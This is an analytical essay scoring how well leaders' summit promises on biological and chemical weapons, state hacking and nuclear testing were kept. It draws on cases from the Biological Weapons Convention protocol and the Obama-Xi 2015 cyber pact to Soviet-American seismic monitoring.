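In July 2001 the US ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, said that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. The Bush administration argued that a cheating government would leave its secret laboratories off the list, so inspectors would spend their time at honest sites, and a clean report might even protect a cheater. It also argued that inspectors could learn trade secrets from American drug companies, which had the most to lose, and weaknesses from American defensive research.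 Critics became more suspicious of the argument about defensive research that September, after *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects, including one to build a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The projects may have been legal, but the government had not disclosed them to other members.

Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, accepted that inspectors would miss things. They argued that a government with a secret program would have to file false declarations every year and risk being contradicted by an employee, a visitor or a customs record. Without the protocol, no one was responsible for asking governments about such programs.

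Both sides could find evidence in Iraq's case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had much stronger powers there than the protocol would have given anyone, yet for four years Iraq denied having had an offensive program. The inspectors found evidence of the program by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq. It had imported about 39 tons of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for much of it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, and in August that it had put them into weapons.

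The American critics were probably right that the protocol alone would not have caught a determined cheater. But the administration offered no other form of inspection, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The draft might have failed even with American support, because Iran and several other countries wanted to use it to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. The effort scores 0.

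### Paying for disarmament

Leaders had more success when they paid for disarmament. In June 2002, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders of the G8 (seven large industrial democracies and Russia) launched the Global Partnership. They promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, to destroy or secure weapons and dangerous materials, starting in Russia. The governments report having spent roughly that much.

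Russia had declared 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, the largest stock in the world. The United States put more than $1 billion into a destruction plant at Shchuchye, in the Urals, and Germany and others helped equip more plants, though Russia paid most of the cost. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The partners also helped Russia scrap most of its nearly 200 retired nuclear submarines. Donors generally paid for finished work and sent staff to inspect it, which gave them a check on progress that most summit promises lack.

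Work on biological weapons received much less money. The leaders did not make it one of their first priorities, and most of the funding came from American programs that were older than the partnership. The money paid for locks and alarms at laboratories and for research grants that gave former weapons scientists a reason not to emigrate. The American programs also cleaned up an island in the Aral Sea where the Soviet military had buried tons of anthrax. Russia never opened its closed military laboratories to donors.

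The chemical work earns a 3 because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the weapons being destroyed, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required. The biological work earns a 2, and it has also proved easy to misrepresent. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that public health laboratories there, which the United States had helped modernize, were making biological weapons. Russia never proved this, and only China voted for its proposal that the UN Security Council investigate.

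### Syria in 2013

The Syrian case also concerned chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Obama threatened air strikes. He and Putin talked on the sidelines of the G20 summit in St. Petersburg in early September, and Putin later said they had discussed putting Syria's weapons under international control. Russia publicly proposed this within days, and on September 14 the US and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a timetable. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals.

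Ships had removed all of the declared chemicals from Syria by June 2014, during its civil war. Crews destroyed the most dangerous ones aboard an American ship at sea while OPCW inspectors watched. The threat of force probably did more than the conversation to make Syria agree, but Russia was the government that could get President Bashar al-Assad to accept a deal, and the summit let the American and Russian presidents meet at a crucial time.

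The score for the declared stock is a 3, but Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors to look for what was left. In March 2026 DiNanno told senators that the United States still aimed to destroy any remnant of Assad's program (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026).

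Russia's declaration was incomplete too. Six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Inspectors had usefully confirmed that each government destroyed the weapons it listed, but they had much less chance of finding any it left out.

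### Trump's proposal to use AI

No American president had backed verification of the biological ban for more than two decades when Trump addressed the United Nations on September 23, 2025. He said that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, called the idea brilliant and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*

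The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings, describes what happened next. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan. When members of the convention met in Geneva that December, the United States held a lunchtime event but submitted no paper on the idea. According to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would cover verification and explain what AI is. DiNanno, the main speaker, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for DNA. He did not discuss verification until his last paragraph, which did not mention AI. Despite Peskov's praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

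DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that his department was trying to set up the system "in the very near term". By early December the department had not presented a system. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) does not list biological weapons among the main subjects of Trump's speech to the General Assembly this September, though he may have mentioned them in passing. The proposal scores a 0.

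Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argues that experts were too quick to criticize the technology. He agrees that AI cannot verify compliance with the convention by itself, but thinks it matters more that the US government, which had long resisted verification, now claimed to want it. He urges diplomats to hold Trump to that claim and warns that the opportunity will pass if nobody uses it.

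The technical doubts still seem serious. AI could help with the kind of work that exposed Iraq, since it can compare more purchases, shipments and scientific papers than any team of analysts could. But governments would have to hand over the records, and many of the most revealing ones are confidential. Better analysis would not have saved the trilateral process, which failed because Russia would not open three military laboratories.

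### What the members are negotiating now

The slower effort in Geneva has gone further than Trump's. In 2022 the convention's members created a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on their agenda after 21 years. In February 2026 they agreed that a review conference next year should set up another group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to look only at the core bans on making and keeping weapons, while many other countries wanted it to cover more of the convention, including the promise to share peaceful technology.

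By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally settled 93.5 percent of the text of their report, including nearly everything on what the verification talks would cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Every delegation can withdraw its consent until the whole report is adopted by consensus. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned the references to legally binding measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls, an old point of dispute, as still deeply contested.

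The working group scores a 1, and national leaders contributed little to it. Even if it succeeds, the members will have agreed only to discuss how they might check one another's compliance, while AI is beginning to make dangerous biology easier. Its final session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the 2027 review conference does not act on the group's report, the next conference is not due until 2032.

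## Did summit promises reduce hacking by states?

Hacking is harder to inspect than work on biological weapons, because hackers don't need a laboratory and can work from any office with an internet connection. No government has let another inspect its hacking units. Still, one promise between leaders seems to have held for a while. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets by hacking to help its own businesses. Chinese thefts from American companies then stayed low for about two years, though fear of American sanctions probably did more to keep them low than the promise did.

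| Promise | What outsiders saw afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obama and Putin, 2013: direct lines for cyber incidents | The United States used one in October 2016 | 1 |
| Obama and Xi, 2015: no theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Fewer known thefts until about 2017, then a revival | 2, then 0 |
| Obama and Xi, 2015: a ministers' dialogue and a hotline | Meetings on schedule until the end of 2016 | 1 |
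| G20 leaders, 2015: the same ban on commercial theft | No reporting and no new body | 0 |
| Biden and Putin, 2021: expert talks on ransomware | Russia arrested 14 people | 2, for a few weeks |

### The threat of sanctions

For years, Chinese hackers had been stealing designs, prices and negotiating plans from American companies. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced many of the thefts to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Obama raised the problem with Xi when they met in California that June. But Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just begun to reveal how widely the United States itself hacked, and Beijing called the American complaints hypocritical.

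American officials then tried punishment, and in May 2014 prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. These were the first American charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking. The officers were never likely to stand trial. China protested by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the assets of people and companies that profited from such thefts. By late summer newspapers were reporting that his staff had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies. On September 16, just over a week before Xi's state visit, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

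Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have spoiled Xi's first state visit to Washington, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* (Council on Foreign Relations, late 2018). China had until then rejected the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for profit. The United States had not proposed a ban on commercial theft to a UN group of experts that reported in July 2015, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). Xi accepted such a ban two months after that report. A reversal that fast suggests that the summit, or China's fear of losing it, made a difference.

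### What Obama and Xi agreed

The promise was narrow. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise still allowed ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden the theft of more than 21 million people's personnel records from a US federal agency, which the United States had discovered earlier that year. Officials believed the hackers were Chinese.

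Xi also admitted no wrongdoing by making the promise. Shortly before the visit, he had told *The Wall Street Journal* in written answers that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form, as Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted at the time. The text was a political commitment, and a writer for War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, thought even "agreement" too formal a word for it.

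The two presidents also set up procedures for following up on their promises, which most summit promises lack. Ministers would hold a dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, and review how quickly each government answered the other's requests for help with investigations. A hotline would handle disputes about those requests, and a separate group of senior experts would discuss rules for states. On the Chinese side, the dialogue included the ministries responsible for police, intelligence and justice, and the office that regulates the internet. It did not include the military, although the five men under indictment were army officers. *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, observed that China had agreed to discuss commercial spying but had excluded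 the PLA's role from the talks.

The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016, as promised. China's police ministry reported in August 2016 that the hotline was running, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. There is no public record of anyone using it in a serious dispute. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement, which met once, in October 2017.

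Other governments soon adopted the distinction too. China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada. In November 2015 the G20 leaders, meeting in Antalya, Turkey, declared that no country should hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. This helped Washington because the rule could no longer look purely American. But the G20 leaders asked nobody to report on compliance and created no body to receive complaints, so their statement scores a 0.

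### Did the thefts fall?

At first, nothing seemed to have changed. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, said that hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to break into five technology companies and two drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. Menn (2015) reported in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* that the attempts began on September 26, the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike counted 11 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). Its software blocked them all, so nobody saw what the hackers were after, and the blog emptywheel (2015) objected that the sightings did not prove a breach of the pact. In November, Bill Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said he had "no indication" from companies that anything had changed.

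The best numbers are in *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security firm FireEye's review of its own cases since early 2013. It found 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the intrusions, 182 were into American networks and 80 into networks in 25 other countries. FireEye saw more than 70 intrusions in progress in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

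FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. Thefts continued after the summit. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them spent months in the network of an American technology company, collecting files on navigation software.

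These figures are incomplete because FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and of victims who asked for its help. Its monthly totals also count every intrusion still in progress, so they would fall if companies expelled hackers sooner, even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. The totals for the last few months are probably too low. By Mandiant's figures, a typical victim in 2015 took almost five months to discover an intrusion, so many intrusions under way in May 2016 would not have been discovered by June. This delay exaggerates the end of the decline but cannot explain a fall that had lasted two years.

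The US government was slower to reach a conclusion. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. They said the theft from Trimble took place in the winter after the summit. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting thefts of trade secrets from American networks, according to the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. That December prosecutors charged two men who had allegedly spent years breaking into firms that run other companies' computer systems. Prosecutors said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

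The most informative judgment came from Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and can see much that private firms cannot. In November 2018 he said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. According to Bloomberg, he said the deterioration began the previous year. Joyce was accusing China at the time and had no reason to exaggerate its compliance, so his account supports a score of 2 for roughly 2015 to 2017.

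### Why a breach is hard to prove

Violations of China's 2015 promise are harder to prove than violations of a missile ban, where finding a banned missile is enough. An accuser would have to show who hacked a company, that the Chinese government directed or knowingly supported the hackers, and that the purpose was commercial.

Analysts identify hackers, a task called attribution, by accumulating small clues such as the language settings in malicious software, the hours when the hackers work and the servers they reuse. Hackers can plant false clues, though FireEye argues that over time careless mistakes usually give them away.

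Linking the hackers to a government is harder. FireEye describes the Chinese groups as a mixture of soldiers, intelligence staff, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and says it often cannot tell how far the state directs them. A government can always say that a contractor was acting independently.

The commercial purpose is the hardest part to establish, because the same file can be useful to both an army and a company. Trimble's technology guides tractors, and satellite navigation also guides missiles. The Diplomat points out that a stolen weapon design helps the military and also enriches the factory that builds the weapon. FireEye says that only someone who could see how the thieves used the data could be certain. For this reason, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that "obviously or blatantly" broke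 the agreement, even as American officials were accusing China of ignoring it (CNAS (2018)).

An intelligence agency may have better evidence, such as messages intercepted inside the hackers' own network, but it would lose its source by publishing them. The public therefore relies heavily on firms like FireEye and CrowdStrike, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Indictments help because prosecutors have to name people, dates and victims, but few of these cases reach court. One exception is the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium extradited in 2018. A jury in Ohio convicted him of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets, though he worked mainly by courting employees, not by hacking.

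The part of the 2015 text about requests for help with investigations avoided most of this difficulty, because it is easy to record whether a government replied and how long it took. The two governments could have published a count of requests and replies without proving who had hacked whom, but they never did.

### What made China hold back?

The decline began within weeks of the charges against the five officers, which suggests that the indictments mattered. FireEye thinks Beijing took them more seriously than most Americans did. Mandiant's report had already shown that outsiders could trace Chinese hackers to a particular army unit.

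But Xi had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. He had taken personal charge of internet policy in February 2014 and was prosecuting officers who used state resources for private gain. Some of the groups that hacked American companies were also hacking Chinese ones, according to The Cipher Brief, a news site on intelligence. These motives would explain fewer amateurish thefts even without American pressure. The formal reorganization gathered the army's hackers into a new branch only on December 31, 2015. That was too late to have started the decline, though preparations probably began earlier.

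Another explanation, from Segal and Laskai, is that Beijing may already have been planning to move the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and accepted a diplomatic reward for the change. If so, China meant to make its theft harder to detect rather than end it. The December 2018 charges support this, since prosecutors traced the hacking campaign back to 2014, when FireEye's totals were starting to fall.

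Segal and Laskai also suggest that China kept the promise while it was getting something in return. In 2015 China reduced its hacking in the United States but increased it in Southeast Asia, so it still had the ability to hack. From 2017 the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and then imposed tariffs, and Chinese officials may have decided that they had little left to gain from keeping the promise.

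Better concealment probably explains part of the decline, but it is hard to reconcile with Joyce's account, because the NSA was well placed to notice hackers whom private firms had missed. Most likely, exposure and indictments made crude theft riskier when Xi already wanted more control over it, and the threat of sanctions then pushed him to make a public promise. The summit served as a deadline and gave American officials a standard they could later accuse China of breaking.

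### Hacking that the promise did not cover

China is still interested in American companies. CrowdStrike's 2026 report on technology companies attributes more than 58 percent of targeted intrusions by state-backed hackers to groups linked to China. But American officials now worry more about hacking that the 2015 promise did not cover. In 2023 Microsoft and the US government disclosed that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into power, water, communications and transport networks. It stole little and seemed to be waiting. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war, and that American attempts to deter it have not changed its behavior.

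The closest thing to a rule against hiding in another country's infrastructure networks is in the UN experts' report of July 2015, which Obama and Xi both welcomed. Under the report, governments should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. This does not clearly cover hackers who have entered a water company's network but not yet damaged anything.

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. This was ordinary espionage, which the 2015 text permits. The Trump administration prepared sanctions over it but paused them in December 2025 to protect a trade deal with Beijing, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. In 2015, by contrast, the approach of a summit had made the threat of sanctions more effective.

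Trump said he raised cyberattacks with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Xi responded by talking about American attacks on China, and Trump told reporters, "what they do, we do too." CSIS calls this a surprising concession. The 2015 agreement had already taken for granted that both governments spy, but it rested on a distinction between spying and stealing trade secrets for companies, which Trump's remark blurred. The United States has always maintained that it does not steal trade secrets for its companies. Neither government's official summary of the meeting mentioned hacking.

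In August 2026 the Justice Department said that hackers working for China's military and intelligence services had compromised NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several other federal bodies, according to Raw Story's *Massive spy campaign exposed Trump DOJ and the Senate to exploit* (2026). The FBI also seized internet addresses that the hackers had used. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman denied the accusation and said the NSA had planted tools in China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time, to prepare for large-scale sabotage. If both accusations are true, the two countries are doing the same thing and could in principle promise each other to stop, but neither could confirm that the other had removed its tools.

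The US government planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks when Xi visited in September, according to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." On December 4, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool to breach systems that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). The breaches happened while Trump was in China, according to a Daily Mail account cited in *Trump's boast comes back to haunt him amid alarming new revelations* (Raw Story, 2026). The CIA system was unclassified, and spying on government agencies would not have broken the 2015 promise.

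### Washington and Moscow

At the G8 summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, two years before the agreement with Xi, Obama and Putin announced channels to keep a cyber incident from growing into a crisis. The White House cyber coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Technical teams would exchange warnings about malicious software, and either government could send questions through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already carried notices about missiles. Obama and Putin also created a working group, which lapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the lines stayed open.

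The United States used one of them during the 2016 presidential election, after Russian military hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and passed them on for publication. Obama first confronted Putin in person at the G20 summit in China in September, and later said he had told him to "cut it out". On October 31 the administration warned Russia in writing, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, that servers in Russia were targeting American election systems and that the United States would consider such interference unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial.

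Obama said afterwards that his officials saw no further tampering with the voting process after September. But emails that the hackers had stolen kept appearing online until election day, and nobody outside Russia knows whether it had planned to do anything more to the voting systems. The channels score a 1 because the American message arrived and somebody acknowledged it. They were designed to clear up misunderstandings, such as one government mistaking a criminal's attack for an act of war, but in 2016 the American government believed it already understood what Russia was doing.

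Joe Biden asked Vladimir Putin for help against criminal hackers. In May 2021 a Russian-speaking gang, DarkSide, locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. At their Geneva summit that June, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and the two agreed that experts would discuss the problem. Two weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked as many as 1,500 businesses through a software supplier, Kaseya. Biden called Putin on July 9 and said he expected action.

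The experts met several times, and the Americans gave the Russians information about particular suspects. In September 2021, a senior FBI official said he saw no sign of a Russian crackdown. On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses, arrested 14 suspected members of REvil and seized millions of dollars in cash and cryptocurrency, all at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

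Russia had very rarely arrested hackers for attacking foreigners, so the arrests were a change in its conduct, and the US government could compare them with its own list of suspects. They were also easy for Putin, because Biden had asked him to act against criminals, which he could do without admitting that his government had done anything wrong. Hours before Russia announced the arrests, hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack.

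Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the arrests. In April 2022 a Russian Security Council official said that Washington had closed the channel. Without further American evidence, the Russian case shrank. Courts eventually convicted eight of the men, mainly of trafficking in stolen payment-card data, and four were released in 2025 because they had already served their time.

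## What have unofficial talks contributed?

Governments often break off official talks in protest, as China did with American military commanders in 2022. Private citizens can keep talking, because their conversations do not look like a reward to the other government. In October 1962 a group of prominent Americans and Soviets meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, decided to finish their conference after Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba.

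Unofficial talks also let scientists and former officials work out technical ideas that their governments have not asked for. Participants can find out how far the other government might compromise, since either government can disown what its citizens suggest. But participants can't commit their governments to anything, so an idea matters only if one of them can get it to someone with power.

### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

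The best-documented case began with a dispute over whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited Reagan to do the same. Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification. His administration also accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

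*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes how unofficial talks led to an agreement to monitor nuclear tests. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, suggested that private groups set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. The following May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that NRDC and the academy run seismic stations together around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed the agreement.

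The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off the instruments if Soviet testing resumed, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing, and the project helped Velikhov argue against resuming tests. On July 9 the Communist Party leadership formally approved the project in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), which put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and ordered an interview with him in the newspaper *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists.

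The Americans began work in Kazakhstan the same day. Within a week they had placed about a dozen instruments at the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986). Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official in the Reagan administration, publicly criticized the project while other officials quietly helped, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the American method for measuring one. They declined, and did not reach Nevada until 1988.

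Seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake because the two produce different mixtures of waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other. Instruments close to a test site can also pick up rapid vibrations that fade over long distances, which makes small explosions easier to spot. The scientists eventually put their seismometers in boreholes about 100 meters deep, away from the noise at the surface.

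In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the stations, as Cochran (1989) describes in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*. An instrument 255 kilometers away clearly recorded a 10-ton blast, one fifteen-thousandth of the 150-kiloton limit, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

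The explosions also helped to measure how well the rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves, which affected whether Soviet tests appeared to break the limit. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a blast's energy, so a Soviet test looked bigger on a seismograph than an American test of the same size. In 1965 the formula based on Nevada made an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska look like 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that the US government knew it needed a correction for Soviet tests but used only about half of what the data suggested, and they blame this for the accusations of cheating. Paine worked for NRDC, but the government's later wording supports him. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

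The project showed less about whether a total test ban could be verified. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the agreement required the instruments to be off during those tests. Three stations around a known site also could not reveal a secret test elsewhere, or a small bomb muffled by being exploded in a large cavern. The project's more important finding was that the Soviet government, which had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, would let Americans put scientific instruments near one of its most secret sites.

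### From a private experiment to a signed treaty

On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC gave its project in Kazakhstan some of the credit, because moderates such as Les Aspin saw a possible change in Soviet attitudes to verification. But the measure predated the project. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, then a congressional aide, recalls that he and his colleagues had been working on it since early 1986 as part of a broader campaign to freeze the arms race. He says even advocates of a test ban "had given our legislation no chance", so the news from Kazakhstan may have supplied some of the votes. Congress dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit.

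In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey take over the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, even as a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from there. In April 1988 a group of American universities and the Geological Survey began a joint program with the Soviet academy, and public money replaced NRDC's. By then, according to *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990), NRDC and the academy had agreed to move the stations to new places, including the towns of Arti and Obninsk. The protocol to the 1974 treaty names both towns as sites where the United States could measure Soviet tests.

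President Bush and Gorbachev signed that protocol at their Washington summit in June 1990. It scores a 3 because it provided for inspectors, on-site measurements and exchanges of data. It is also an example of a private experiment becoming part of an agreement between leaders. Van der Vink and Paine consider this a poor result. They argue that the Reagan administration renegotiated the old limit partly to put off a complete ban. The United States stopped testing in 1992 because Congress forced it to, and the 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force.

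Another private idea had a larger physical effect. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, and suggested diluting the highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as reactor fuel. The two governments adopted the plan. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads, compared with the several tons removed during the Nuclear Security Summits. The fuel supplied about half the needs of American nuclear power plants. The plan succeeded partly because Russia needed the money, which came to roughly $17 billion.

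Even a good technical idea could go unused if governments were unwilling to adopt it. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles on ships from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Velikhov arranged for American and Soviet scientists to test this on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead at distances of up to 70 meters. Neither government used the method in a treaty.

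### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

Scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain had been meeting since July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Conferences grew out of that meeting. In 1960 the magazine editor Norman Cousins started the Dartmouth Conference, the group that met in Andover. It brought together well-connected citizens of many professions. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences created a committee on arms control to talk to foreign scientists, including Soviet ones. Its members, among them the physicists Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, had advised the American government on nuclear weapons.

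These groups contributed an early idea to the test ban negotiations, but informal talks also led to a misunderstanding. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could monitor a test ban with few foreign inspections. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Informal conversations between Americans and Soviets had led him to believe that Kennedy would accept so few inspections, but Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev felt deceived. Cousins visited him in April 1963 and tried to explain. That summer the two governments agreed on a treaty that avoided the question of inspections by banning all tests except underground ones.

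Political scientists have made stronger claims for the scientists' influence. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a small group of American experts developed the theory of arms control around 1960, brought it into the US government and then spread it to the Soviet Union. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash with helping to prepare the 1972 ABM Treaty, because Soviet scientists learned there why missile defenses could speed up the arms race.

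American scientists had been making the case against missile defense at Pugwash since 1964, but Soviet Premier Kosygin still rejected it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Soviet government changed its mind over the next few years, though the talks may not have been the only reason. By then the United States had announced its own missile defense, and the Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and easy to overwhelm. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand a choice they already had reasons to make because of the expense and American competition.

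The evidence is better for Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to stop tying the INF Treaty to SDI. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, who told Soviet colleagues in April 1985 that once both countries were cutting their missiles, "there would be no political support for Star Wars". Two weeks before Gorbachev dropped the link, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, argued for doing so at a forum in Moscow. A few days before the announcement, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended the same step in a memorandum about a visit by Henry Kissinger and other former American officials. Gorbachev was therefore hearing this advice from several sources, and at least some of it had come through private meetings.

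Pugwash as a whole is harder to judge. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *Scientists, Transnational Networks, and the Complexity of Nuclear Histories*, note that many relevant documents remain secret and that people in or close to Pugwash wrote several accounts of it. Insiders have obvious reasons to judge it generously. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists had discussed biological weapons at Pugwash for years, but Nixon's decision to give them up and Britain's draft treaty explain the convention much better.

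Critics have also accused Western participants of unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy. Pugwash worried about this, and broke with its first patron, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, when his antiwar activities began to look pro-Soviet. The Soviet government decided who could attend and what visitors could see. In February 1987, the party's Central Committee refused Velikhov's request to show Americans a laser site that the Pentagon had described as a threat to satellites. He got the Americans in two years later, and they found weak, outdated lasers.

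Government control also helped make these contacts useful. Velikhov could get permission for the seismometers in a weekend because he was close to Gorbachev, whom he had accompanied to Britain in December 1984. An independent Soviet scientist might have spoken more freely but could not have arranged access to a test site. Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists had easier access to their leaders than American scientists, who had to compete with many other groups.

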